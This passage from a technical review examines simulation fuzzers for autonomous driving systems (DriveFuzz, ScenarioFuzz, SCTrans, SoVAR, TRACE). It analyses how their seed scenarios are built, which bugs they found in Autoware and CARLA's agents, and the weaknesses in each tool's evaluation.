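One of these bugs affects Autoware at the bottom of a steep hill. The car still points downwards while the road ahead flattens out, so the lidar beams hit the road surface. Autoware mistakes the road for a massive obstacle, stops and never moves again. The slope has to be steeper than 30 degrees (a 58% gradient), so few real streets would trigger the bug.

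Another bug makes Autoware lose track of its position when the car drives under a bridge it has already driven over, as can happen on a cloverleaf interchange. Kim and colleagues think Autoware matches its surroundings to the map by latitude and longitude but not by altitude. A seed on an ordinary street can't produce a route over and then under the same bridge, however many cars the fuzzer adds.

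Sharp right turns are a more everyday problem. Autoware steers towards a point ahead on its path, and by default that point is too far away. At low speed, the car therefore cuts the corner, drives over the kerb and hits a fence or street light. Most intersections have a turn that can trigger this.

Road shape matters for some of the other 11 bugs too. Behavior Agent checks for obstacles only in its own lane, so it misses cars when it turns into another road at an intersection or a roundabout. To expose this bug, the fuzzer needs a seed with such a junction and a mutation that puts a car there.

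Four of the 11 bugs are arguably not faults in the usual sense. In these, another vehicle hits the ego vehicle from the side or from behind, and the ADS does not try to avoid it. scenoRITA blames the other car for rear-end crashes like these. Kim and colleagues count such cases because they treat the bugs as security weaknesses. They reason that an attacker can deliberately steer a car into the ego vehicle, and that the lidar detects it approaching. They list the cause as a missing feature.

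Bad weather apparently contributed little to the bugs. Kim and colleagues found that weather made no difference to any of the 11 bugs that involve another actor or object, and none of the other bug descriptions requires rain, fog or darkness. Starting every seed in sunshine therefore did no obvious harm, though the weather mutations may have been too weak a test, particularly in combination with traffic.

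### What the dry run removes

The dry run shows that the mission is achievable, which the map alone does not. Predefined waypoints do not always guarantee a route, although Kim and colleagues say they do. In one of the CARLA bugs, the map listed a dead end blocked by gas tanks as a valid lane, and the ego vehicle followed its planned route into it and got stuck. The dry run also saves time, because if the ADS fails on the empty road, most mutated versions will probably fail in the same way, and each takes 150 seconds to run.

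But a failed dry run may also mean that the ADS has a bug, and the algorithm discards the mission in either case. Suppose Autoware fails on nine out of ten interchange missions. The algorithm will try about 80 missions, discard 72 and return eight clean seeds. If Autoware failed on only one in ten, the algorithm would also return eight clean seeds, after about nine attempts. The two corpora would look alike, and the fuzzer would spend its whole budget on roads that Autoware can already drive.

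A tester could avoid this loss by logging each failed mission and rerunning it with a second driver, such as a simulator autopilot that has the exact position of every object. If the second driver reaches the goal, the mission is achievable and the ADS probably has a bug. If both fail, the map is a more likely cause.

The 17 bugs that need only a road, a sign or a mission are also puzzling given the filter, since many of them should have shown up in the dry run. Kim and colleagues do not explain why the dry run did not reveal them.

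A few of the bugs could easily have gone unnoticed in a dry run. Autoware fails to recognise traffic lights, but it would still pass if the light happened to be green. It also ignores stop signs, and the oracles that Kim and colleagues describe don't check for that, so the fault might stay hidden until a mutation added cross traffic. The corner-cutting bug appears at low speed, and the car may have been going faster on the empty road than it later did in traffic.

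The traffic-light fault can dominate the results once fuzzing begins. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran DriveFuzz with Autoware 1,000 times, and 169 runs triggered an oracle. Of these, 150 included a red-light violation and only 23 a collision. Autoware may not be the only cause, because Yang and colleagues report that its traffic-light module has compatibility problems with CARLA. They switched off the red-light check for Autoware in their own experiments.

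Other bugs are much harder to reconcile with a dry run:

- Autoware stops for good at the bottom of the steep hill, which should trigger the immobility oracle.
- Behavior Agent treats a stop sign as a red light and waits forever for it to turn green, which should trigger the same oracle.
- Autoware plans an impossible path when its goal is unreachable, but the dry run is supposed to exclude unreachable goals.
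- Behavior Agent always stops more than 10 metres short of its goal. DriveFuzz's code counts a goal as reached within 2 metres, according to Yang and colleagues, so a dry run that required a completed mission would reject every seed for this system.

An inconsistency in the description of the dry run may explain the last of these. The text says that the ADS must complete the mission, but the published algorithm checks only that no violation occurred. Kim and colleagues list this bug as a failure to complete the mission, not as immobility, so the looser check might have missed it.

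Another possibility is that one system drove all the dry runs and both systems then used the seeds, but this can't be the whole explanation. Autoware should have failed on the steep hill, and Behavior Agent should have got stuck at the stop sign. Kim and colleagues may also have counted bugs they noticed during the dry runs. That would explain more than the other possibilities, but nothing in their description confirms it.

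Chance may also have played a part. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated one scenario 20 times with the same version of Apollo, which avoided a collision in 16 runs and crashed in the other four. A single dry run would miss a bug that appears this often 80% of the time, and five dry runs would all miss it 33% of the time. In a larger test of 6,158 scenarios, *DeFT* found 187 collision scenarios whose outcomes changed between repetitions. One of the three CARLA bugs that DriveFuzz found is that the simulator occasionally gives inconsistent results. Still, chance is a poor explanation for something that Behavior Agent does at every stop sign.

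### The 26 bugs that AV-Fuzzer would miss

Kim and colleagues claim that AV-Fuzzer is bound to miss 26 of the 34 bugs. They read its source code and compared what it can generate and detect with what each bug requires, but did not run it. The code fixes where the two other cars start and checks only for collisions between vehicles. Kim and colleagues say that DriveFuzz reproduced all five of AV-Fuzzer's crash types, and they match these with the other eight bugs.

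The argument is convincing for many of the 26 bugs, even without an experiment. AV-Fuzzer has no puddles, and a search that stays on one road can't take the ego vehicle over a bridge and then under it. But the figure also reflects differences other than seeds. Eight of the 33 new bugs never caused a collision in DriveFuzz's runs, so AV-Fuzzer would probably have missed them even with ideal seeds. Adding oracles for speeding and immobility might have been enough to detect some of these. The 26 also include the three bugs in CARLA, which the original AV-Fuzzer could not have found because it used a different simulator.

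The claim that DriveFuzz reproduced all five of AV-Fuzzer's crash types also needs some care, because AV-Fuzzer tested Apollo, while DriveFuzz tested Autoware and Behavior Agent. A match therefore means a similar traffic situation, not the same fault. For example, in one of AV-Fuzzer's crash types, Apollo mistook two cars driving side by side for one, but none of the eight matching bugs has that cause.

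When Yang and colleagues later gave both fuzzers the same seeds and oracles, DriveFuzz found an average of 23 unique violations on Autoware and a reimplemented AV-Fuzzer found 20.5. These figures count violations rather than bugs, so they don't refute the claim, but they suggest that AV-Fuzzer's original set-up limited its results.

### The feedback experiment

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the driving score helps the search. They fuzzed Autoware for six hours from a single seed, with and without the score as feedback, and repeated each version three times. DriveFuzz found an average of 19 violations with feedback and 10 without. At 150 seconds per run, six hours allow about 144 runs, so the failure rate was roughly 13% with feedback and 7% without.

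All 19 violations came from three bugs that Kim and colleagues had already found, so the conference slides are wrong to describe the result as about twice as many bugs. The three bugs are Autoware's failures to avoid a moving object ahead, a vehicle approaching from the side, and one approaching from behind. Two of these are the missing features described above, for which one could reasonably blame the other driver. Kim and colleagues do not say how many of the three bugs the version without feedback found. If it found all three, feedback produced only more examples of the same bugs.

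The seed had also already exposed the bug with the vehicle approaching from the side, so every run started from a road where a failure was known to be reachable. That may not matter much for this bug, because Kim and colleagues found that almost any vehicle or pedestrian coming from the right direction would trigger it, so many other seeds would probably have worked as well. A fairer test would have started from a random sample of the 40 seeds and counted distinct bugs.

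Kim and colleagues acknowledge that feedback can also misdirect the search. The fuzzer may settle on scenarios with poor driving scores and miss bugs that are largely unrelated to clumsy driving. Their example is a fake curved lane painted on a straight road. An ADS that followed it smoothly on to the pavement would keep a good score until it left its lane.

The experiment can't show whether feedback helps find the bugs that depend on the road, because DriveFuzz does not mutate the map or the mission.

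## ScenarioFuzz: seeds extracted from road maps

Unlike DriveFuzz, ScenarioFuzz takes its missions from the structure of the map. A program divides the map of a simulated town into small areas, such as junctions, and stores the routes through each area for later tests.

### The trouble with random points

Wang and colleagues object to DriveFuzz's random missions because two random points on a city map can be far apart, which makes runs long. DriveFuzz's randomly placed actors may also never cross the ego vehicle's path. Some are placed where no vehicle belongs or can't reach their destination.

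Limiting the distance between the start and goal does not guarantee a short route. Yang and colleagues drew random missions in CARLA's Town01 with the two points meant to be 100 to 200 metres apart. The routes averaged more than 500 metres by road, and the longest was 1,437 metres. At 30 km/h, the longest route takes almost three minutes, but the ego vehicle passes a car parked 40 metres from the start after about five seconds.

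The alternative in AV-Fuzzer and SAMOTA is to set up each starting scene by hand, which is slow and produces few seeds.

### How a map file describes roads

OpenDRIVE is a file format for road networks, published by the standards body ASAM. Every CARLA map is based on it, according to CARLA's *3rd. Maps and navigation*. In ASAM's *10.3 Road linkage*, a road can have a predecessor at its start and a successor at its end. Where the continuation is ambiguous, as at a crossroads, the road must link to a junction instead. Each possible way through the junction has a separate connecting road. Lanes also have their own links.

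CARLA has a function that returns the starting and ending waypoints of every lane on a map. These pairs form a directed graph, with waypoints as nodes and lanes as the links between them. The graph shows which lanes a vehicle can lawfully reach from a given lane.

### Crawling the map

ScenarioFuzz turns this graph into a seed corpus as follows:

1. It finds all the traffic lights and clusters them by position, so that the lights of one junction form one group.
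2. It attaches the nearest nodes to each group. Each group and its nodes become a seed.
3. It clusters the remaining nodes by position, which gives seeds for places without traffic lights.
4. In each seed, it finds the node with the most connections and uses it to classify the type of road.
5. It adds the feasible paths between the nodes, the centre point, and other map data such as nearby signs and lane-change rules.

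The traffic lights come first because clustering by position alone might split a large junction in two or merge it with its neighbour.

*Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) uses a junction in CARLA's Town04 that is a suitable example. Four roads meet there, each with one lane in and one lane out. Suppose the centre is at (0, 0), the edges are 10 metres away, and each corner has a traffic light. Traffic drives on the right, so a northbound car enters at (2, −10) and leaves at (2, 10). A bend without lights is 150 metres to the east.

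The crawler groups the four lights and attaches the eight nodes where lanes enter or leave the junction. The nodes at the bend are too far away, so they form a seed of their own. From each entry a car can turn left, turn right or go straight on, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 paths. (At a T-junction, each entry would have only two ways out.) The stored seed looks like this:

| Field | Content for this junction |
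|---|---|
| Waypoints | Four entries and four exits |
| Traffic lights | Four positions |
| Road type | Crossroads |
| Paths | 12 |
| Centre | (0, 0) |
| Other map data | For example, a speed-limit sign on the southern road |

Crawling five CARLA towns took 223.2 seconds in total, far less than the about 100 minutes DriveFuzz needs for 40 dry runs, and the corpus can be reused as long as the maps stay the same. But the crawler only checks that a path exists in the graph, not whether a driving system can complete it.

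### How the stored paths constrain mutation

When ScenarioFuzz mutates the mission, it picks one of the seed's waypoints as the start and then one of the stored paths from that waypoint. A tester can also ask for left turns only. Other actors get their positions and paths from the same seed, so the whole scenario takes place in one small area.

If the ego vehicle enters the example junction from the south and turns left, six of the nine stored paths that begin on the other three roads cross or join its route, including the path of an oncoming car going straight. If ScenarioFuzz picks one of the nine at random, there is a two in three chance that the routes conflict. To collide, the vehicles must also arrive at about the same time, which is much more likely when they start 20 metres apart than when one has a kilometre to drive.

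The actors move in the same four ways as in DriveFuzz, except that linear actors follow a stored path instead of heading straight for their goal. For a manoeuvre, ScenarioFuzz cuts the path into roughly one segment per eight metres. It then varies the speed on straight segments and changes the angle of turns by up to 20 degrees. It keeps these vehicles between 3 and 10 metres per second (about 11 to 36 km/h), which is plausible at a junction but much too slow for the motorway in Town04.

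ScenarioFuzz draws values at random in the first of three mutation cycles. In later cycles it starts from the scenario with the worst driving score and changes each value by at most five steps. If one step of rain is one percentage point, for example, 40% rain can become anything from 35% to 45%.

Stored paths make encounters more likely, but they don't ensure that the ego vehicle has a fair chance to avoid a collision. ScenarioFuzz describes no check that the ego vehicle can stop in time, and it counts every collision as a failure. Some of these collisions happen when a cautious driving system keeps the ego vehicle stopped at an intersection and another vehicle drives into it. scenoRITA would not attribute some of these to the ego vehicle.

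### Predicting failures before simulation

To avoid wasting simulation time on harmless scenarios, ScenarioFuzz makes 100 mutated versions in each cycle, has a neural network estimate how likely each is to fail, and simulates at most three. (AutoFuzz also uses a neural network to choose among scenarios.)

The model is a graph neural network, which takes nodes and links as input. In the left-turn example, the ego vehicle starts at the origin, (0, 0), and its goal is at (−12, 12). The oncoming car starts at (−4, 20). The link for the ego vehicle's route is 17 metres long, measured in a straight line, and is labelled "left turn". The other car's link is 20 metres long and is labelled "straight". Nodes also record traffic signs and the appearance of objects, while the weather is a separate input.

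The network outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 for each scenario. ScenarioFuzz discards scenarios that score 0.5 or lower and runs the three highest-scoring ones that remain. After every 1,000 tests, it retrains the network on the accumulated results, using 80% for training and 20% to check the network.

The inputs that Wang and colleagues list don't include speeds, puddles or the driving system under test. Without speeds, the network can't distinguish a car moving at 3 metres per second from one moving at 10. The network learns from all the driving systems together, which gives it more data but prevents it from learning that one system fails in a scenario that another handles.

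Its predictions correlated only weakly with the actual results, at 0.30, where 1 would be perfect. Its Brier score, which measures the error of predicted probabilities (lower is better), was 0.27. By the usual formula, a model that always answered "50%" would score 0.25. A weak ranking can still be useful when the fuzzer only needs three promising scenarios out of 100.

SAMOTA's simpler network did much worse, with a correlation of 0.06 and a Brier score of 0.81. But it predicts a fitness value rather than a probability, so the Brier score is a poor way to judge it.

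### Six systems and three fuzzers

The main experiment tested Autoware, three end-to-end academic systems (LAV, NEAT and Transfuser), and CARLA's Basic Agent and Behavior Agent. The two CARLA agents receive the exact state of the simulated world, so testing them exercises only planning and control. The experiment used seeds selected at random from the maps Town01 through Town05.

Wang and colleagues compared DriveFuzz, DriveFuzz with the new corpus, and the full ScenarioFuzz. They repeated each test five times. The run counts imply that a test lasted about six hours, or twelve for NEAT, which is slow. The table gives the average number of failing scenarios and the number of runs:

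| System | DriveFuzz | DriveFuzz with corpus | ScenarioFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware | 32 of 61 | 35 of 78 | 38 of 72 |
| Basic Agent | 34 of 95 | 75 of 344 | 90 of 298 |
| Behavior Agent | 62 of 100 | 65 of 303 | 120 of 346 |
| LAV | 23 of 40 | 33 of 75 | 55 of 88 |
| NEAT | 15 of 35 | 22 of 66 | 22 of 76 |
| Transfuser | 33 of 58 | 84 of 132 | 85 of 113 |
| Total | 199 of 389 (51%) | 314 of 998 (31%) | 410 of 993 (41%) |

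Averaged over the six systems, a ScenarioFuzz run took 60.3% less time than a DriveFuzz run, and ScenarioFuzz found 103% more failing scenarios in the same time. The gain was smallest on Autoware, at 19%. DriveFuzz's long random routes easily expose Autoware's failure to recognise traffic lights.

These figures count failing scenarios without removing duplicates, and Wang and colleagues do not report how many distinct bugs each fuzzer found. Their paper does show that DriveFuzz's collisions were less varied and mostly involved fixed structures.

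The time saving also depends on the version of DriveFuzz used for comparison. In this experiment, DriveFuzz's runs took between 233 seconds on average with Basic Agent and 1,359 seconds with NEAT, compared with 150 seconds in the original evaluation. Slower hardware and slower driving systems may explain part of the gap, but the routes were probably also longer than those in the original seeds.

The six-hour comparison with AV-Fuzzer and SAMOTA covered a straight road, a crossroad and a T-junction. On the T-junction, ScenarioFuzz found 40 failing scenarios, SAMOTA 5 and AV-Fuzzer 4. Over all three roads, ScenarioFuzz's collisions fell into 17 types, compared with three types each for the other two. AV-Fuzzer found more failures than ScenarioFuzz on the straight road (60 against 33), but its collisions there belonged to only two types. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeds, because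 ScenarioFuzz could also add pedestrians and puddles and had a wider choice of weather.

### The corpus and the prediction model

Adding the corpus to DriveFuzz cut the time per run by 54% on average and raised the number of failing scenarios by 63%. The corpus therefore accounts for most of the time saving and more than half of the extra failures.

It achieves this by allowing more runs. The number of runs rose from 389 to 998, while the share that failed fell from 51% to 31%. The lower failure rate makes sense because a long route gives a driving system more turns and traffic lights to get wrong.

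The rest of ScenarioFuzz raised the share of failures back to 41% with almost the same number of runs. Nearly all of this gain came from Behavior Agent, LAV and Basic Agent. On the other three systems together, the full tool found only four more failing scenarios than DriveFuzz with the corpus.

The prediction model can't take all the credit for this gain, because ScenarioFuzz also mutates differently and can change the mission. Wang and colleagues tried to separate these parts by running four variants on Autoware for six hours each:

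- random mutation
- two-stage mutation, which is random at first and then searches near the worst-driven scenario
- random mutation with the prediction model
- two-stage mutation with the prediction model

The variants with the model found failures faster, and random mutation alone stalled after about three hours. The model also improved with more data, mainly between 2,000 and 3,000 past tests. But these results all come from Autoware, where everything ScenarioFuzz adds to the corpus raised the average only from 35 to 38 failures in the main experiment, so the model's effect there is probably small.

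No test in the main experiment reached the 1,000 runs needed to train the model once, so the model must have been trained on results from earlier tests. ScenarioFuzz averages about 137 seconds per run, so collecting 3,000 results takes roughly 114 hours on one simulator. A team with earlier results can reuse them, but a team starting afresh would need far more time to collect them than it would save in a six-hour session.

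Yang and colleagues found some evidence that the other parts of ScenarioFuzz matter too. When they started it from the same scenarios as the other fuzzers instead of from its own corpus, it found an average of 36 unique violations on Autoware, compared with DriveFuzz's 23.

*SimADFuzz* (2024), which describes another fuzzer with a learned filter, suggests that filtering works best with a good mutation strategy. The complete tool found 24 unique violations in three hours, compared with 14 for a version with random selection and mutation. When the developers kept the filter but mutated at random, the number of unique violations stopped growing.

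### Fifty-eight bugs and 54 kinds of collision

ScenarioFuzz exposed 58 bugs in the six systems. Wang and colleagues count any departure from expected performance or safety standards as a bug, so the total isn't directly comparable with DriveFuzz's 34.

Several of the bugs concern perception. Autoware's lidar processing missed objects below a certain height, including children and people lying on the road. Reflections from walls, slopes and trees also disrupted Autoware's object detection and position estimates. Transfuser failed to detect red objects, and NEAT's perception became much worse at night or when several objects were close together.

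Other bugs appeared when traffic crossed an intersection from the side. Autoware gave itself the right of way and did not yield, while the other systems tended to stop and remain stopped.

Wang and colleagues say that mutations of weather, light, shape and colour exposed the perception bugs, and that the corpus helped find the planning and control bugs by giving the vehicles sensible positions and routes. This is plausible, but they did not repeat the bug search without the corpus.

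ScenarioFuzz groups collisions by clustering features from the paths of the two colliding parties together with features from the prediction model. People then reviewed the clusters and removed duplicates, which left 54 types of collision. Two collisions with the same pattern of movement count as one type even if they happened in different places or weather.

### Errors and gaps in the map

A corpus taken from a map contains the map's mistakes. If the link for the left turn from the south were missing in the example junction, the crawler would store 11 paths instead of 12, and no mutation could produce that turn. Nobody would notice, because the remaining paths would work normally. The crawler would presumably also accept false links, such as the falsely listed dead end that DriveFuzz found.

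Such mistakes may be common outside CARLA. Lógó, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Analysis of OpenDRIVE Models for Advanced Autonomous Vehicle Simulations*, examined a professionally made map of a bypass in Karlsruhe. Its geometry was accurate to the centimetre, but its 886 lanes formed 467 disconnected pieces. However, their checker may be too strict, since it also reported 72 errors in a simple four-way junction exported from professional road-design software.

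The driving system may also use a different map from the simulator. Yang and colleagues report that the separate map file for Town05 has faults that can stop Autoware from changing lanes or finding a route. The system under test may therefore be unable to follow a path in the corpus, and the fuzzer would report the stationary car as a failure.

Even if a map has no errors, seeds extracted from it can cover only the road types it contains. Town01's junctions are all T-junctions, and Town02 is a smaller version of Town01. Among the first five towns, CARLA's documentation mentions a roundabout only in Town03. The experiments left out Town06, which has many motorway entrances and exits, and Town07, which has narrow country roads. In the main experiment, ScenarioFuzz drew its seeds at random, so it seldom picked rare road types. A tester could avoid this by filtering the corpus by road type and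 giving each type a quota, as DriveFuzz does.

The proportions of the simulated roads can matter as well. *CrossTraffic* (2026), which describes a tool that checks road designs against US standards, reports that only 57% of the parameters in Town01 passed, compared with 91% in Town05. One reason is that Town01's lanes are 4 metres wide, about 34 centimetres more than the standard allows. A car that drifts within its lane is less likely to cross the line there. (Some of the other failures mean little, because the tool judged tight city bends by the rules for a 55 mph highway.)

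Generated maps could add more variety. *Automatic Map Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2022) proposes maps that leave out duplicate intersections and maximise the variety of the rest. *RoadWeaver* (2026) generates whole road networks in which valid paths connect 99.8% of node pairs. A crawler could extract seeds from such maps in the same way, although a generated junction may not resemble any real one.

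### Learning from past failures

The prediction model may steer the fuzzer towards the kinds of failure already in its training data. ScenarioFuzz trains the model only on scenarios it has simulated, and once the model is in use, its predictions determine which scenarios ScenarioFuzz simulates. If the model wrongly assigns a confidence of 0.3 to a scenario that would cause a new kind of failure, ScenarioFuzz never runs that scenario, so the failure never enters the training data.

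Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model misses some failures, including cases where a car speeds, gets stuck, stops short of its goal, or leaves the planned route or the expected area. ScenarioFuzz limits how often it reuses a successful seed, which keeps it from testing only one junction. But this doesn't help with an unfamiliar failure at a junction it tests regularly.

A tester can also accept predictions only when they are clear. In a baseline from *SimFusion* (2026), a model predicts a scenario's score with a margin of error. If the whole range lies on the pass side or the fail side, the tester accepts the prediction. Otherwise, the tester runs the simulation. ScenarioFuzz could also reserve one of its three runs in each cycle for a random scenario. This would make it somewhat less efficient, but the model might then learn from failures it would not have predicted.

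## SCTrans and Bug2Scenario: seeds from recorded traffic and earlier failures

A map shows where vehicles can drive but not how people drive there. SCTrans converts recordings of real traffic into simulator scenarios and uses them as seeds. Other tools rebuild crashes from police reports, and Bug2Scenario starts from simulated scenarios in which the ADS has already failed. Recordings contain behaviour that few testers would think to write down. But that behaviour was a response to one particular driver, and the system under test may drive quite differently.

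### From a recording to a scenario file

*SCTrans* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used three public datasets. highD contains traffic on German motorways, inD contains traffic at German intersections, and CommonRoad combines traffic with driving tasks for testing planning software. The files record each road user's position, direction and speed over time.

Simulators and driving systems can't read these files. To make one recording usable in both CARLA and LGSVL, SCTrans has to produce seven files: a scenario file for each simulator, four map files in different formats, and a package of road graphics for LGSVL. The conversion goes as follows:

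1. Existing software converts the inD and highD files into CommonRoad's format, so SCTrans has only one traffic format to deal with.
2. Other existing tools convert the maps. Dai and colleagues had to repair some of these, including one that left out traffic lights and signs.
3. SCTrans matches each object in the recording to its equivalent in the simulator's format, using rules that Dai and colleagues wrote by hand. For example, a car recorded at 15 m/s becomes a waypoint with a target speed of 15 m/s.
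4. SCTrans fills in anything the simulator requires but the recording lacks.

This takes about 100 seconds per recording, nearly all of it for the maps. The resulting seeds are much larger than DriveFuzz's, which contain little more than a map name and two positions. For one inD intersection, the CARLA scenario file alone has 24,033 lines.

Dai and colleagues chose 2,000 recordings at random, half from CommonRoad and a quarter from each of the other two datasets. Six files were faulty, which left 1,994 scenarios. The three datasets contain more than 13,000 recordings, so the corpus could grow considerably. Researchers have to request the files by email and promise not to use them commercially, according to the dataset's record, *SCTrans* (2023).

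### What SCTrans guesses or leaves out

When the simulator's format has no equivalent for a recorded element, SCTrans uses the closest match. CARLA's scenario format has no motorcycles, so SCTrans converts them to bicycles. A motorcycle recorded at 80 km/h would become a bicycle at 80 km/h, which loads without errors but isn't physically plausible.

When a value is missing, SCTrans uses a default or random one. CommonRoad's format does not describe the weather, so SCTrans picks it at random. The traffic in a foggy scenario may therefore have been recorded in clear weather, with drivers going faster than they would have in fog.

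The datasets don't describe buildings or vegetation either, so the simulated roads have none. Other vehicles can still block the ego vehicle's view, but a pedestrian can't step out from behind a building.

Dai and colleagues report that SCTrans changed or filled in about 0.3% of the data fields. Even this small share could include major changes to a scene, because an average scenario file has about 10,000 fields and most of them presumably describe positions and speeds. SCTrans could turn a sunny scene into a foggy one and still preserve more than 99% of the fields.

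### How well the converted scenarios work

All 1,994 scenarios loaded in both simulators, so Dai and colleagues call them all usable, but this is validity only in the first sense. When they ran the scenarios, 59 runs failed with Apollo in LGSVL and 659 (a third) failed with Autoware in CARLA. They attribute 600 of the 659 failures to Autoware, which could not plan a path in some complicated situations, and the rest to CARLA.

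As a check, SCTrans ran the same 659 scenarios with Apollo in LGSVL, and all of them worked. But LGSVL reads a different scenario file, so this is better evidence that the recordings are sound than that the CARLA files are. A dry run like DriveFuzz's would throw out many of these scenarios for Autoware, including some that might reveal faults in its planner.

Dai and colleagues measured diversity with labels from ISO 21448, a safety standard for driving systems. The standard has 119 labels for things like road shape and weather, 56 of which can appear in a simulation. The SCTrans scenarios cover 44 of these 56 (78.5%), and the best of four existing collections covers 31.

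They also calculated a Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains. The score was 32.9, so the 1,994 scenarios count as about 33 distinct ones when compared by their labels. The best existing collection scored 13.3 with only 41 scenarios. Differences in how the cars move affect the score only if a label captures them, and some of the measured diversity comes from the random weather rather than the recordings.

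In the test most relevant to fuzzing, Dai and colleagues compared 50 randomly chosen SCTrans scenarios with six handmade seeds from earlier fuzzers. They built a fuzzer that mutates scenarios as DriveFuzz does and ran it for three hours on each seed with each driving system. The table gives the average number of collisions per seed. Unique collisions exclude near-duplicates and any that did not recur reliably.

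| Source of seeds | Seeds | Apollo: all | Apollo: unique | Autoware: all | Autoware: unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCTrans | 50 | 86.7 | 3.7 | 84.6 | 3.5 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 2 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| AutoFuzz | 4 | 17.8 | 0.25 | 26.5 | 0.5 |

Across both systems, an SCTrans seed led to about seven times as many unique collisions as a handmade one. This is good evidence that the choice of seed matters, since the fuzzer and the time allowed were the same. But the six handmade seeds produced only six unique collisions in total, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

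It is also unclear whether the recorded seeds did better because they were realistic. A recorded intersection probably contains more traffic than a simple handmade scene, and Dai and colleagues did not compare their seeds with equally dense random traffic.

They traced the unique collisions to nine bugs, four in Apollo and five in Autoware. By publication, developers had confirmed four, all in Autoware. One of these keeps the car moving after it reaches its destination. Two of the unconfirmed bugs, one in each system, are failures to avoid a vehicle approaching from behind, but replayed traffic can easily cause such collisions by itself.

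### Recorded cars do not react

In an SCTrans scenario, the other vehicles follow their recorded waypoints whatever the ego vehicle does. This works well as long as the ADS drives like the recorded driver.

Suppose the original driver kept to 50 km/h, with another car 15 metres behind at the same speed. The ADS is more cautious and slows to 30 km/h. A real driver behind it would brake, but the replayed car continues at 50 km/h, closes the gap at 5.6 metres per second, and hits the ego vehicle in less than three seconds. The simulator reports a collision, although the ADS may have done nothing wrong.

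A different response can also make a dangerous scenario harmless. If the original driver narrowly missed a car at a junction, an ADS that arrives two seconds later may find the junction empty. Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller point out in *Re-Using Concrete Test Scenarios Generally Is a Bad Idea* (2020) that a recorded scenario that was critical for one vehicle or driver may be easy for another.

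Mutation makes the problem worse, because the recorded cars don't react to each other either. If a fuzzer delays one car by a second, the car behind it doesn't brake, and the two may collide before the ego vehicle gets near them.

One remedy is to let a driver model take over the other cars once the ego vehicle leaves the recorded path. The cars can then brake and give way, but from then on their behaviour comes from the model rather than the recording. Another is to keep the replay but use it only where the ego vehicle has to give way, as Li, Sifakis and colleagues advise for all non-reactive traffic. That rules out much of a motorway dataset such as highD, where the most common interaction is one car following another.

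### Crashes rebuilt from police reports

Ordinary traffic recordings contain very few crashes, but police reports describe huge numbers of them. Gambi, Huynh and Fraser (2019) used these reports to generate tests in *Generating effective test cases for self-driving cars from police reports*. Their tool, AC3R, reads a written report and recreates the crash in a simulator within minutes. *AC3R* (2019), a short description of the tool, mentions a large user study that found the simulations accurate.

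A crash described in a report may not fit the roads in the simulator. *SoVAR* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that turns left into another road. If that road is twice as wide in the simulator, the same path takes the car into the lanes for oncoming traffic, so the simulated accident differs from the reported one.

SoVAR therefore keeps the vehicles' actions but recalculates their paths. A language model extracts the road type, the weather and each vehicle's actions from the crash report. A constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, then computes paths that lead to the same kind of crash on the new road. The ADS drives one of the vehicles, while the others follow their computed paths and, like replayed vehicles, don't react to the ADS. Using reports from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, SoVAR exposed five types of safety violation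 in Apollo.

The more recent *TRACE* (Salsabil and Elbaum, 2026) rebuilds the road instead. It takes the coordinates from an NHTSA report, downloads the map of that place from OpenStreetMap, a free online map, and converts it for CARLA. A language model estimates where the two vehicles started, and the tool checks that both positions are on the road and that the vehicles face the right way. The tool then drives both vehicles to the crash site.

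The tool accepts a reconstruction if it meets three conditions:

- The crash happens within 5 metres of the reported location.
- Each vehicle is hit within two clock positions (60 degrees) of the reported point of impact.
- Each vehicle goes straight, turns left or turns right as reported.

Salsabil and Elbaum started with 100 randomly chosen reports and ended up with 52 scenarios:

| Outcome | Reports |
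|---|---|
| Site has an overpass, a tunnel or similar, which the conversion can't handle | 17 |
| Report incomplete | 10 |
| Crash location inconsistent | 8 |
| No collision in the simulation | 13 |
| Accepted | 52 |

A yield of about half is respectable for an automatic process, but the losses are systematic. The process loses cloverleaf interchanges, although DriveFuzz found one of its bugs where a road passes under a bridge. The scenarios also include no pedestrians or cyclists, because the tool kept only crashes between two vehicles, and none of the 52 happened at a roundabout.

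Salsabil and Elbaum checked that the crashes look right when a script drives both vehicles. They did not test the scenarios with an ADS driving one of the vehicles, so they can't say how many of the 52 would remain dangerous. An ADS that approaches the site more slowly than the human driver did might never encounter the other car.

The tool also has to alter the map, because CARLA doesn't let vehicles cross solid lines or drive against traffic. It merges separate lanes into wider roads where vehicles can make these maneuvers. An ADS that plans its route from the altered map might make them too.

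Human crashes are also a doubtful guide to the crashes an ADS will have. Of the 52 scenarios, 23 (44%) are head-on collisions and only three are rear-end collisions, a very different mix from that of robotaxi collisions. Head-on collisions are probably so common here because the reports come from a US database of fatal crashes, and such collisions are especially deadly.

### Simulated and real collisions in California

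California requires companies to report collisions that involve their autonomous vehicles. *Synthetic versus real* (Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, 2025) compares 282 of these reports with 1,049 simulated collisions from the DeepScenario dataset. It leaves out older reports that were hard to read and collisions in which a person was driving. The simulated collisions come from Apollo driving on a map of San Francisco in the SVL simulator, where a search varied the traffic to cause crashes.

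Song and colleagues compared five attributes they could extract from both sources. The table lists the most common values and some that differ greatly between the two sources. A dash means the value never appears in DeepScenario.

| Attribute | Value | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Clear | 86.5% | 50.8% |
| | Cloudy | 7.5% | – |
| | Rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| Lighting | Daylight | 62.8% | 50.4% |
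| | Dark, with street lights | 32.6% | 49.6% |
| | Dusk or dawn | 4.3% | – |
| Road surface | Wet | 6.0% | 49.2% |
| Road condition | Nothing unusual | 96.8% | 100% |
| Collision type | Rear end | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| | Sideswipe | 17.4% | 34.6% |
| | Broadside | 8.5% | 10.4% |
| | Head-on | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| | Vehicle and pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |

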